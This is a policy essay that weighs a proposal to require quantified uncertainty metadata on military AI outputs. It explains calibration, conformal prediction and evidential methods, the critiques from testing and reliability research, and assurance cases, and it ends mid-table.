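# Quantified uncertainty in military AI: whether to require it, and what a standard would have to specify

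## What quantified uncertainty is and what the proposal would change

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) expresses in numbers how far a result may be wrong. The estimate can be a probability, an interval or a set of possible answers. Weather forecasters and calibration laboratories routinely publish such estimates, but developers of artificial intelligence mostly do not. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, that most machine-learning models in practical use cannot output "I don't know".

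Some armed forces want such models to help find and identify targets, where the gap matters more. In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Major Ayla Reed of the US Air Force proposed that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) close this gap by adopting a military standard, a published technical document that becomes binding when a contract cites it. The standard would require every piece of digital information to carry uncertainty metadata, which are machine-readable fields that stay with the data and record how uncertain it is.

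### A best estimate and an uncertainty

Reed took the idea from metrology, the science of measurement, where agreement on a common form took sixteen years. Laboratories had no consensus on how to express uncertainty, so in 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures asked its bureau for a recommendation. Almost all of the 21 national laboratories that answered the bureau's questionnaire thought a common procedure was important, but they did not agree on a method. A 1993 guide settled the matter. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) now maintains the guide, and its core text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

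Under the guide, a measurement result is complete only with a statement of its uncertainty. Suppose a laser rangefinder measures the distance to a building as 2,000 metres, with an uncertainty of 5 metres. The 2,000 metres is the best estimate, and the 5 metres describes how widely the reasonable values for the distance are spread around it.

Uncertainty is distinct from error, which is the difference between the reading and the true distance. The soldier holding the rangefinder cannot know the error without knowing the true distance. If the building is actually 2,001 metres away, the error is 1 metre and the uncertainty is still 5. Taylor and Kuyatt (1994), in *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, point out that a result can have negligible error and a large uncertainty. The dangerous case is a large error with a small stated uncertainty.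 This can happen when a rangefinder has a fault that nobody has noticed, because the guide assumes only that the person measuring has corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognise.

A *standard uncertainty* is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread. When many small influences push a reading up or down, the plausible values form a bell-shaped curve called the normal distribution. However wide the curve is, 68.27% of the area under it lies within one standard deviation of the centre, so plus or minus one standard uncertainty covers about 68% of cases. The US standards institute NIST gives 95.45% for two standard deviations and 99.73% for three.

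The 68% figure depends on the bell shape. NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* ties the figure to results calculated from a good number of separate quantities that contribute comparable amounts of uncertainty. If a manufacturer promises only that a reading lies within 10 metres of the truth, and values near the middle of that range are no more likely than values near its edges, Taylor and Kuyatt would assign a standard uncertainty of 10/√3, or 5.8 metres. Plus or minus 5.8 metres then covers 58% of the range. Reed reads "y plus or minus u" as an interval that contains the exact value. That is a much stronger claim, because with a standard uncertainty and a bell curve, the value lies outside the interval about one time in three.

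### From measurements to machine-learning outputs

Levene, a scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, argues in the post *Uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that an AI output can often be viewed as the result of a complex measurement. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) also counts computational processes as measurement. Software that interprets images does not measure anything in the everyday sense, and how well the analogy with measurement works depends on the output.

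Suppose a drone is filming a road, and software detects a vehicle in the video. A classifier, a model that picks a label from a fixed list, labels the vehicle a missile launcher. A tracker locates it, a database match adds its identity, and a planning tool proposes a strike.

The guide's approach suits the tracker, which produces a quantity, a position in metres. The classifier's output is a label, such as "missile launcher", which can't be given a plus-or-minus range. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) classes such a label as a nominal property, a category with no order or size, and notes that the measurement guide does not cover uncertainty about nominal properties. The paper proposes giving every possible label its own probability, for example 80% missile launcher, 15% fuel truck and 5% crane.

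A percentage of this kind can leave a good deal out. Bilson and colleagues count five sources of uncertainty in a classifier's output:

- errors in the training data, including wrong labels
- inputs that do not settle which class is right
- the choice of model
- the values fitted to the model's parameters
- noise in the new image

Methods differ in which of these they capture. In one of Bilson and colleagues' two case studies, the method explicitly models four of the five. The other case study uses a neural network, and its method does not separate them.

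### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the outputs it marks 90% are correct. To check calibration, an evaluator sorts outputs into bands by stated probability and counts how often the label was correct in each band. In the invented figures below, two classifiers have each processed 1,000 vehicles, half of them missile launchers, and each has put 100 vehicles in every band.

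| Stated probability of "missile launcher" | Average in the band | Actual launchers per 100, classifier A | Actual launchers per 100, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5% | 5 | 14 |
| 10–20% | 15% | 15 | 22 |
| 20–30% | 25% | 25 | 30 |
| 30–40% | 35% | 35 | 38 |
| 40–50% | 45% | 45 | 46 |
| 50–60% | 55% | 55 | 54 |
| 60–70% | 65% | 65 | 62 |
| 70–80% | 75% | 75 | 70 |
| 80–90% | 85% | 85 | 78 |
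| 90–100% | 95% | 95 | 86 |

Classifier A is calibrated, but classifier B is too extreme at both ends. Launchers make up 86 of the 100 vehicles B marks at about 95% and 14 of those it marks at about 5%. The *expected calibration error*, the figure researchers usually publish, is the average gap across the bands, weighted by the number of outputs in each. It is zero for A and 5 percentage points for B. B's *maximum calibration error*, its largest gap, is 9 points. Valdenegro-Toro suggests this measure for uses where risk matters most.

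Classifier C gives every vehicle a 50% chance of being a launcher. All its outputs fall in one band, and half the vehicles in that band are launchers, so its calibration error is zero. But C only gives the base rate, the share of launchers among all the vehicles, so a commander learns nothing from it about any particular vehicle. Valdenegro-Toro lists this as a degenerate case of calibration. Similarly, an interval wide enough to contain every possible value is never wrong, but it is uninformative.

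The Brier score penalizes the trick. An evaluator takes the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for a launcher, 0 for anything else), squares it, and averages the squares over all outputs. Lower scores are better. Using the band averages, A scores 0.17, B 0.20 and C 0.25. B is miscalibrated but still gives its user more information than C does. A contract clause that required only low calibration error would accept C and reject B.

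*Coverage* is the equivalent measure for intervals and sets, the share of cases in which they contain the true value. If a tracker issues "90%" regions for 500 vehicles and 450 of the vehicles are inside their regions, coverage is 90%, which matches the stated level. Width has to be reported with coverage, for the reason just given.

### One output and the average

If classifier A had to choose the likelier label for every vehicle in the table, it would be right 750 times in 1,000. Its average reliability is therefore 75%, but its reliability varies widely between vehicles. A is right 95% of the time for the 200 vehicles in the two outermost bands, and 55% of the time, barely better than chance, for the 200 in the two middle bands. An operator assessing one vehicle needs the figure for that vehicle, which a test report with a single accuracy score does not contain.

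The individual figures also let the system abstain, which means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when it is too uncertain. If A answered only in the outermost bands, its error rate would fall from 25% to 5%, and people would have to look at the other 800 vehicles. No such rule helps with C, because every output is the same.

But nobody can check one output's probability by itself. If a vehicle marked 95% turns out to be a fuel truck, that doesn't show the probability was wrong; A's top band should contain five such vehicles, and it does. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that calibration can be measured only over a whole dataset. The dataset also has to be large. With 100 vehicles in the top band and a true rate of 95%, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard uncertainty of about 2 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point would take about 1,900 vehicles in that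 band.

### Noise, ignorance and change

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Haze between the drone and the road causes it, and so does disagreement among annotators about what a blurred image shows. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as too little relevant training data. If the training images contained one launcher for every hundred trucks, or no launcher under camouflage netting, more images of launchers would reduce it.

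For a military buyer, the distinction determines what to spend money on, though the boundary is less fixed than the names suggest. Bilson and colleagues observe that how well the inputs can determine an object's class depends on which inputs the designer chose. If a launcher and a crane truck look alike from above, no number of extra daylight images will separate them, but a radar might.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes three forms, illustrated here with vehicles on a road. The inputs can change, as when snow falls on vehicles that appeared in the development data only in summer. The mix of labels can change, as when the enemy withdraws most of its launchers and the trucks remain. The meaning of a label can also change, as when commanders start to count a civilian lorry with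 a launch rail as a launcher. After any of these changes, the system's stated probabilities may no longer match the observed frequencies, even if an evaluator once confirmed that they did.

### Where the numbers come from

The easiest figure to obtain is the raw score. A neural-network classifier usually ends in a step called softmax, which converts its internal totals into positive numbers that add up to one. These look like probabilities, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) treats them as a heuristic, with no guarantee that they are accurate. Training usually pushes the score of the labelled answer towards 100%, which encourages overconfidence.

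Rescaling corrects a classifier's raw scores after training. In temperature scaling, the developer divides the internal totals by a constant T before the softmax, choosing the T that brings stated probabilities closest to observed frequencies on a set of labelled cases. With two labels, a T of about 1.6 would turn classifier B's 95% into 86%, the rate the evaluator counted. The more likely label stays the same for every vehicle, so accuracy does not change.

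An ensemble is a group of networks, typically five, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The user averages their outputs. Where the outputs differ, the training data probably did not determine the answer, so the spread of the outputs serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one.

Bayesian methods replace each of the network's internal weights, normally a single number, with a probability distribution, and average the predictions over all the weights that are plausible given the training data. Nobody can do this exactly for a network with millions of weights. One common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off and records how much the predictions vary. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, which uses a standard collection of handwritten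 digits, Monte Carlo dropout cut calibration error by around 40%.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, works on top of any existing model. Its product is a list of labels with a guaranteed coverage, in place of a probability for one label. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the usual procedure, here with a target of 90%:

1. Set aside about 500 labelled images that the model did not meet in training.
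2. For each, subtract the model's score for the true label from one. A high result means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 500 results from lowest to highest and take the 451st as the cut-off.
4. For a new image, list every label whose score is at least one minus the cut-off.

The list then contains the true label with a probability between 90% and about 90.2%, however poor the underlying model, but a poor model produces lists too long to be useful. The guarantee requires what *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calls exchangeable data, meaning roughly that new cases could trade places with the calibration cases without anyone being able to tell. The coverage is also an average over many cases, so it isn't guaranteed for the particular vehicle on the screen. Higher coverage targets need more calibration data. By the formula in *Theoretical Foundations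 of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a developer who wants 99% coverage and has fewer than 99 calibration cases always gets the complete list of labels.

### What each step from camera to strike could report

| Step | Output | Number it could report |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | A box around a vehicle in the video | Probability that the box contains a vehicle |
| Classifier | "Missile launcher" | A probability for each label, or a set of labels with stated coverage |
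| Tracker | A position on the map | A standard uncertainty in each direction, or a region with stated coverage |
| Database match | A link to a known enemy unit | Probability that the link is right |
| Planning tool | A proposed strike | Probability of hitting the target, if the earlier steps are right |

The detector can give an uncertainty figure only for objects it detects. If it misses a school bus, it draws no box around the bus and reports no uncertainty for it. The tracker's figure can be misread because position has two dimensions. If the north–south and east–west errors are independent and equally large, a circle with a radius of one standard uncertainty contains the vehicle only 39% of the time, not the 68% that applies in one dimension. A database match can be wrong because the vehicle belongs to a unit that isn't in the database, and comparing entries does not reveal this error.

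The analogy to measurement does not hold for the planning tool's recommendations, because a recommendation such as "strike this vehicle" has no true value to compare it with. The tool can report a forecast, such as the chance that a given missile hits, and somebody can later check it by counting hits. Whether the strike is justified is not a frequency, so it cannot be checked this way. JCGM's guide makes the same distinction for ordinary measurements and does not cover how to use an uncertainty to decide whether a course of action is safe.

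### What the proposal would change

Parts of this chain already have a place for the number. MISB 0903, a metadata format for targets in military video, includes a "Target Confidence Level" field, according to *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, documentation from the software vendor ImpleoTV. Haivision's *Monitoring VMTI Metadata* describes a viewer that can display a label and a confidence for each target if the processor at the source supplies them. An operator who sees 95% in the field still cannot tell from the figure whether it is a raw softmax score or a probability that someone has compared with outcomes.

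Under a binding standard, a contractor would have to fill the field for every output with a number of a defined kind and form. Someone would also have to check that number by collecting labelled cases from the conditions in which the system will work (the sensors, places, weather, targets and enemy behaviour) and counting as in the table above. Reed specifies that the metadata would go on each piece of data, down to the readings of an F-16 mechanic's fault-code reader, whether or not an AI model uses it yet. She is much less specific about the check. She notes that many acceptable methods exist for generating the statistical figures, but sets no test that a figure must pass. Classifiers A, B and C would all satisfy a rule that required only a number.

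## The case for requiring uncertainty on every output

Reed starts her case from the claim that the US military needs AI only as a means to observe, orient, decide and act faster and better than an enemy. The Air Force strategist John Boyd called this cycle the OODA loop. Machines can run the loop faster than people, but nobody has settled how much they should decide when people may die as a result.

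Reed sees three problems with military AI: the ethics of giving a machine authority to use force, the cost of a system compared with its military value, and how far people should trust the output. Her remedy for all three is to attach a figure for uncertainty to every output. Commanders could then set a minimum level of certainty for each kind of action, and an operator or a program could compare the figure with the minimum before acting.

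### From a fault code to a target

Every weapon system would have to store the uncertainty figures as metadata and show them in its user interface. Some figures would come from measurement, as with a rangefinder, and others from statistical estimates inside a model.

Reed wants the rule to cover even systems without AI, and she uses the F-16 to illustrate why. A mechanic plugs a reader into the aircraft and gets fault codes. The reader contains no machine learning, and perhaps no model will use its data for years. But the Air Force might one day compile the readings from the whole fleet and pass them to an outside model that forecasts depot repairs. Unless the reader recorded how reliable each code was, that model would have to treat doubtful and sound readings alike. Reed also cites research in which models trained on data with known uncertainties were less prone to overfitting, which means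 matching the training data so closely that predictions for new cases suffer.

Reed's drone example adds propagation, the calculation of a result's uncertainty from the uncertainties of its inputs. A remotely piloted aircraft is filming a possible target. The sensor may be out of adjustment, an enemy may have tampered with the video stream, and the intelligence that told the operator where to point the camera may be wrong. Reed wants a figure for each of these, and a calculation that combines them into a single certainty of x percent that the target is correct. The mission commander would then decide more quickly whether to engage.

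In her third example, the figure controls what the machine does. A model matches infrared sensor data to known objects in space:

- Above 95% certainty, the system updates the National Space Defense Center's catalogue automatically.
- Between 75% and 95%, it may look for a match in signals intelligence that is itself more than 75% certain, or it may send the case to a person.

Reed gives no rule for a match below 75%. A wrong catalogue entry is also much easier to correct than a wrong strike, so the example shows her mechanism in a fairly low-stakes setting.

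### Ethics, cost and trust

Reed thinks the usual ethical question, whether a machine may decide on an action that kills people, has no single right answer. She would have the Pentagon sort military actions into those a machine may take alone never, sometimes or in part, and always. Each group, or each specific action, would get a minimum certainty that depends on how critical the action is. The scheme is attractive because commanders already act on uncertain information, and a stated minimum turns an unspoken tolerance for error into a rule that others can read, criticise and change.

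The law of armed conflict is compatible with that starting point. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law requires reasonable, good-faith judgements based on the available information, not absolute certainty. It is harder to say whether a threshold can replace such a judgement.

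Reed illustrates the cost problem with a battalion of fully autonomous "killer droids", which would be a waste of money if policy forbade machines to decide to kill. If each job had a minimum level of certainty, an acquisition official could check whether a system meets it, and stop paying for autonomy that nobody will be allowed to use. Uncertainty figures for individual components would also show where a better sensor or more data would help most. These figures cover only part of a system's military value, because a system that reports its uncertainty perfectly can still be too slow or too easy to shoot down.

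Reed cites a 2020 RAND study that traced most concerns about military AI to trust. She compares the machine to a human partner, whom people learn to rely on through two-way communication. A running estimate of the machine's uncertainty would let the operator rely on the machine when uncertainty is low and check its work when uncertainty is high. Conlon (2025), writing about uncrewed aircraft, similarly argues that a machine's assessment of its own competence can bring operators' trust into line with the machine's ability to meet the mission's goals, which sometimes means trusting it less.

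### Metadata before policy

Reed wants the metadata now because the policy will take time. Technical work stalls if developers wait for the Pentagon to decide what machines may do alone, but if they build systems without uncertainty fields, a later rule will have nothing to refer to. With those fields, a policymaker could set a threshold such as "above 95%" years later and apply it to one component or to the final output.

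There is a good practical argument for requiring an uncertainty field on every output. If a sensor doesn't record how reliable a reading was, nobody can easily reconstruct that five years later, whereas a threshold in software is easy to change. The argument also works for people who disagree about autonomous weapons, since a strict policy and a permissive one could both use the same field.

But the choice of metadata field limits which policies are possible later. Suppose the field holds the classifier's probability for its most likely label, and a later policy caps how often a system may mistake a civilian fuel truck for a missile launcher. Officials couldn't check compliance from the stored probabilities without also testing the system on fuel trucks. The timing is also hard to reconcile with Reed's argument about cost. An acquisition official can reject an unusable system only once the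 minimum levels exist, and under her plan those may come later than the metadata.

### The Pentagon's five principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. Reed argues that her standard would serve all of them:

- *Responsible*: the figures inform human judgement and give an empirical basis for developing and using AI.
- *Equitable*: developers can measure bias with many of the same statistics, and then address it.
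- *Traceable*: figures at every level let an investigator follow a poor result back to the component that caused it.
- *Reliable*: developers can find the inputs that contribute most uncertainty and improve them.
- *Governable*: minimum levels of certainty mark the limits of what a system may do by itself.

The link to equity is the weakest, and Reed qualifies it later in the article. She writes that quantified uncertainty lets people inspect a model but does not necessarily make it fairer, because people still choose the data and the assumptions. A classifier could be calibrated over all the vehicles in a test and still be overconfident about the trucks of one region. Traceability is also conditional, because an investigator can use the figures to find the faulty component only if that component reported high uncertainty when it failed. The rangefinder with an unnoticed fault would not have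 reported high uncertainty.

### The difficulties Reed concedes

Reed admits that most of the metadata does not exist, because measuring uncertainty is generally costly. She argues that the Pentagon should require it. A requirement would make contractors produce the figures, but it would not lower the cost, which she does not estimate. She thinks propagating uncertainty is probably feasible for engagements that involve a wing or a battalion, but a model of a whole campaign, with political, economic or nuclear factors, may need more computing power than anyone could supply in real time.

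Her concession that many methods are acceptable matters more than she acknowledges. *Measuring Classification Decision Certainty and Doubt* (Berenbeim, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute and the research company SRI International, defines certainty as the gap between the probability of the top label and that of a rival. If a classifier gives a vehicle an 80% probability of being a missile launcher and a 15% probability of being a fuel truck, its top probability is 80%, but its certainty over the fuel truck is 65%. The output would pass a 75% minimum for top probability but fail the same minimum for certainty.

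The confusion extends beyond one paper. The Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques Center of Excellence (STAT COE), which advises US defence test teams, noted in 2022 that the terms and definitions of uncertainty quantification vary by discipline. In interviews reported in *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024), metrologists named AI and machine learning among the areas that still lacked guidance on calculating uncertainty. Reed can fairly reply that standards exist to end such confusion, as the measurement guide did for laboratories, but her proposal leaves the choice of method open.

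Another difficulty is that uncertainty may grow as systems combine more inputs, until the final figure is useless. If twenty independent steps each had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 36%. Reed suggests, half seriously, that this might be a mathematical proof of the "fog of war". She replies that a commander could still use the figures on individual components to judge which inputs to rely on and which to doubt, and that sound military judgement would matter as much as ever. This is a reason to keep the metadata, but Reed gives up the single figure on which the drone example depends. She also expects operators to examine how the inputs are related when they have time, outside high-stress engagements, but the drone's commander has to decide during one.

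Finally, users may misread even a well-calibrated figure. Reed cites research showing that both experts and lay people use mental shortcuts to interpret uncertainty. She also quotes a warning from the research organisation MITRE that users who do not understand a system's controls may gain an illusion of clarity, or pick the setting that gives the answer they want. She proposes testing displays with their intended users and showing data scientists something different from what operators see in combat. For operators, she suggests starting from the intelligence agencies' "words of estimative probability", stock phrases such as "likely" that stand for rough ranges of probability. These steps are sensible, but they require research whose results she cannot know in advance.

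### What the case depends on

Each of Reed's examples depends on different assumptions. The space rule works only if the matching model is calibrated for the sensors and objects in use that day. The drone example also requires a valid way of combining the figures, and a commander who decides better with the combined figure than without it. If a strike is to follow automatically, a minimum on that figure must be a sound basis for authorising force. The F-16 example depends on tagging every reading being worth the money, even though no model will ever use many of them. Reed reports no trial of her scheme that would test any of these assumptions.

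Some uses of uncertainty figures would still work if several of these claims were false. An engineer looking for the weakest sensor in a system needs figures that rank the sensors in roughly the right order, but doesn't need a combined figure or a threshold. Letting a machine act alone requires much more than a rough ranking.

### Defence research on unfamiliar inputs

Independent support for Reed comes mainly from researchers who wanted classifiers to flag cases unlike anything in their training data. The largest effort was the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), a US–UK basic research programme that ran from 2016 to 2021. According to DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021), the programme joined the two countries' army and defence laboratories with about 70 academics and research staff in a consortium led by IBM. One of its aims was AI that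 helps users quickly reach an appropriate degree of trust when they make high-stakes decisions. This aim is close to Reed's third problem, and the programme was working on it years before her article.

*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018), a paper sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, explains why one probability per label is not enough. If an image lies close to an equal number of training examples from two classes, the classifier should give each class about half its belief, with low uncertainty, because it has plenty of evidence for both. If an image lies far from all the training examples, the classifier should have little belief in either class and high uncertainty. A classifier that outputs only probabilities could give each class 50% in both cases.

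Their method distinguishes the two situations by counting evidence. With two classes and N relevant examples, the uncertainty is 2/(N + 2), and the method divides the remainder between the classes in proportion to the number of examples of each. The uncertainty is 1 with no examples, 0.5 with two, and 0.02 with 98.

Kaplan and colleagues show what this could add with an invented peacekeeping operation. A commander has to send medical supplies through a city that two factions share. Route B passes a marketplace, where a neural network labels the activity on a surveillance camera as normal or violent. A second model combines the camera's output with attendance at each faction's civic centres and estimates how safe each route is, using 100 days of records. Attendance is normal at both centres, and the estimates for Route B depend on the camera as follows:

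| Camera's output | Belief that Route B is safe | Belief that it is dangerous | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Violence | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Unfamiliar activity | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Violence in the market on a day of normal attendance is so rare that the model has the equivalent of only about two days' evidence, and its uncertainty jumps to 0.48. In the last row, the network cannot interpret the video. The system alerts the commander, whose staff watch the footage and see the crowd dancing in sync. Local experts explain that the two groups dance this way before attacking a common enemy, and the commander orders a heavy escort on the ground and in the air.

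The story supports Reed's proposal to inspect the components of uncertainty better than her proposal to set a minimum probability. Converted into a single probability, the last row gives Route B about an 85% chance of being safe, which would satisfy a 75% minimum. A rule of that kind could have sent the convoy out lightly protected. Knowing that the uncertainty came from the camera helped the commander, and Reed falls back on inspecting components in this way when she concedes that combined figures may become useless.

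For the camera's part of the system, the programme used evidential deep learning, which replaces a network's final softmax step with outputs that represent the amount of evidence for each label. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the fault this method is meant to correct, using a rotated image of a handwritten 1. An ordinary network confidently labelled the image a 7 between about 70 and 100 degrees, and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. An evidential network should find little evidence for any digit at those angles. The paper also adds a table of how harmful each confusion would be. The table determines the choice only when evidence is scarce, so the network picks the most likely label when it is confident and avoids risky ones when it is not.

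The DAIS ITA programme's own summary, *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, states that the method can detect unfamiliar inputs and that accuracy rises when the system defers its most uncertain cases. It proposes using the method for target classification, but the tests used simulated and academic data, and the summary calls for military datasets. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) then ordered a trial of the method in a Ministry of Defence scenario to help operators calibrate their trust. Dstl's *Call-Off Tasking Form* scheduled the trial for late 2021 and early 2022 as part of a £247,000 contract.

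Later work casts doubt on the uncertainty figures that evidential methods produce. Epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge, should shrink towards zero as training data accumulate. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved that in a wide class of evidential methods it does not, because training steers the network towards a fixed spread that does not depend on the number of examples. They conclude that these methods can detect unfamiliar inputs but quantify uncertainty poorly. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) also find that the resulting uncertainty is only relative. It can indicate that one image is stranger than another, which is enough to send the strangest images to a person, but a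 commander cannot compare it with a fixed 95% minimum. Shen and colleagues got better results by adding uncertainty about the model itself, which requires more computing.

### Civilian standards and the response to Reed

Civilian standard-setters have reached part of Reed's conclusion for different reasons. The British standards body BSI has posted a proposal, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, for an international standard to be developed jointly by the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Its reasons are about safety. Training data often cannot represent every situation in which people will use a system, including some that its developers barely covered, and good uncertainty estimates can help operators monitor the system while it runs. The proposal lists nine related AI standards, published or in preparation, none of which covers uncertainty quantification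 in detail. It also calls for criteria that an outsider can verify objectively. But because the proposal is about AI systems, it does not support requiring uncertainty on the output of a fault-code reader that contains no AI.

*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats uncertainty quantification as an example of a measurement that certifiers of robots and other physical AI systems could rely on, and tries it on a system that detects drones. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) made the complaint behind all this work before Reed's article did, objecting that many machine-learning techniques do not quantify uncertainty. It also discussed the OODA loop and metadata in the same context.

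Nobody appears to have endorsed or rebutted Reed by name since Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, published her article on 28 April 2023. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, is the closest to a reply; it also builds on Boyd but does not mention her. Pfaff accepts calibration and similar measures for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the answer. He thinks they help least with predictions of enemy intent and with plans, since a failed plan may still have been the best one available. He still wants systems to show their uncertainty, but he thinks high uncertainty should prompt commanders to reconsider how they understand the situation. Under Reed's space rule, it determines whether the machine may proceed without them.

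## Two cases against a blanket requirement

Pfaff objects to relying on calibration for plans and forecasts. Two broader arguments against a universal requirement apply even to outputs that people can check, such as the label "missile launcher". Testing specialists want proof that a whole system works when its users operate it, and an uncertainty figure on each output provides little of that proof. The Pentagon's current leaders want to field AI sooner and with fewer conditions. Neither group argues against Reed by name or against uncertainty figures themselves, but both groups' reasons are also reasons not to require the figures from every system.

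### Testing the whole system

Air Force crews trust a new aircraft from the start, because for 70 years the service's testers have found the limits of each type, published them and fixed what failed. AI has no such record, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that the Air Force requested. The study's committee wants users to build *justified confidence* instead, which rests on evidence from design and operational tests. The justified level of confidence depends on the task, the system's past performance and the user's familiarity with it, and can change over time.

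An unchecked raw score on a screen can look like evidence of this kind and lead operators to trust the system without good reason. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, see a similar danger in language models, because operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

The committee also looks for harm in a different place from Reed. It sorts military AI into three categories according to how much surrounds the algorithm:

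- An *element* is a single component, such as a target detector or a route planner.
- An *independent system* joins elements to other parts, including a user interface. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that finds objects in drone video, is one.
- A *joint cognitive system* includes a person, as when a pilot and an aircraft carry out a mission that neither could manage alone.

Testers can examine an element by itself, but they need to include people when they test a joint cognitive system. Most of the uncertainty figures that Reed wants would describe elements. The National Academies committee found that, in 2023, the Air Force's test tools likewise mainly checked the accuracy of computer-vision models in isolation and did not yet cover what happens when a model becomes part of a larger system.

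Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose two drone systems each watch a road used by 1,000 civilian fuel trucks. The first has a well-calibrated classifier that mistakes 10 of the trucks for missile launchers. Its crew relies on the displayed probabilities and rejects only 2 of the 10 false labels, so 8 civilian trucks reach the strike list. The second has a cruder classifier that displays no probabilities and mislabels 30 trucks, but its crew checks every label against a second sensor and rejects 27. Only 3 trucks reach the list, so a buyer who compared only the classifiers would choose the system that puts more civilian trucks on the strike list.

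Components can also fail together. If two neural networks each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 cases, both will miss it only once in a million if their failures are independent, but the same fog may cause both to miss it. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which develops software for self-driving vehicles, told the committee that no known technique can analyse such shared failures in neural networks. It described a design that pairs a network with rule-based software and uses a third module, an arbiter, to choose the better decision given the risk. Engineers would not arrive at that design by reading the uncertainty figure on each network's output.

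### Better metrics, same reliability

Researchers at Stanford tested whether a model that improves on one measure of reliability also improves on others. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) funded the work. According to CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, the team evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use in satellite images. The technical paper, *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), took its choice of measures partly from emerging regulations. There were five:

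- accuracy on data similar to the training data
- accuracy on data that differs from it somewhat
- the ability to recognise data that differs from it greatly
- calibration
- accuracy on inputs that an adversary has altered

Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five measures. For instance, adding slightly edited copies of the training images helped classifiers handle somewhat different data, but did not clearly improve their calibration or their ability to recognise when data was very different. Methods designed to improve calibration generally did not change the other measures. A contractor could therefore meet a calibration clause with a classifier that was no better at noticing an unfamiliar vehicle or resisting a decoy. CSET concludes that a single technical specification for reliability would be a mistake, and that requirements should depend on which kinds of reliability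 matter for a given use.

This is good evidence against treating calibration as a proxy for reliability, as Reed's article nearly does, but weaker evidence against requiring calibration. If an engineer can improve one measure without worsening the rest, a calibration clause does no harm elsewhere, and the sensible response is to add clauses for the other measures.

The measures aren't wholly separate either. Models that began with pre-training, a first round of training on a loosely related task, did better on several measures at once and gained over 10% on a combined score, though they lost a little accuracy on familiar data. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* describes research on AI agents in which larger models were better calibrated and more robust, but some varied more from one run to the next.

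### How an assurance case works

Critics of labelling each output need another form of proof. The leading candidate is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version for the Pentagon, written by a team from its Chief Digital and AI Office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

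They want to end the habit of testing each kind of risk separately. In one of their examples, a security team looks for familiar software vulnerabilities in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, but neither checks whether a doctored image could make it swerve.

Every case under the framework starts from the same top-level claim: within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in service. The word "unacceptable" matters, because Kapusta and colleagues hold that no system is free of risk. The work then has three phases:

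1. *Prepare.* The developer describes the mission and the system, divides the top-level claim into smaller claims, and settles what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will accept it.
2. *Establish.* Assessors test the system, the developer fixes what they find, and they test again. The system leaves this phase only when the people responsible accept the top-level claim.
3. *Maintain.* After fielding, somebody monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

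The framework gives no worked example of a claim, but one for the drone might read, "On this road, in clear daylight, the system will put no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks on the strike list."

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
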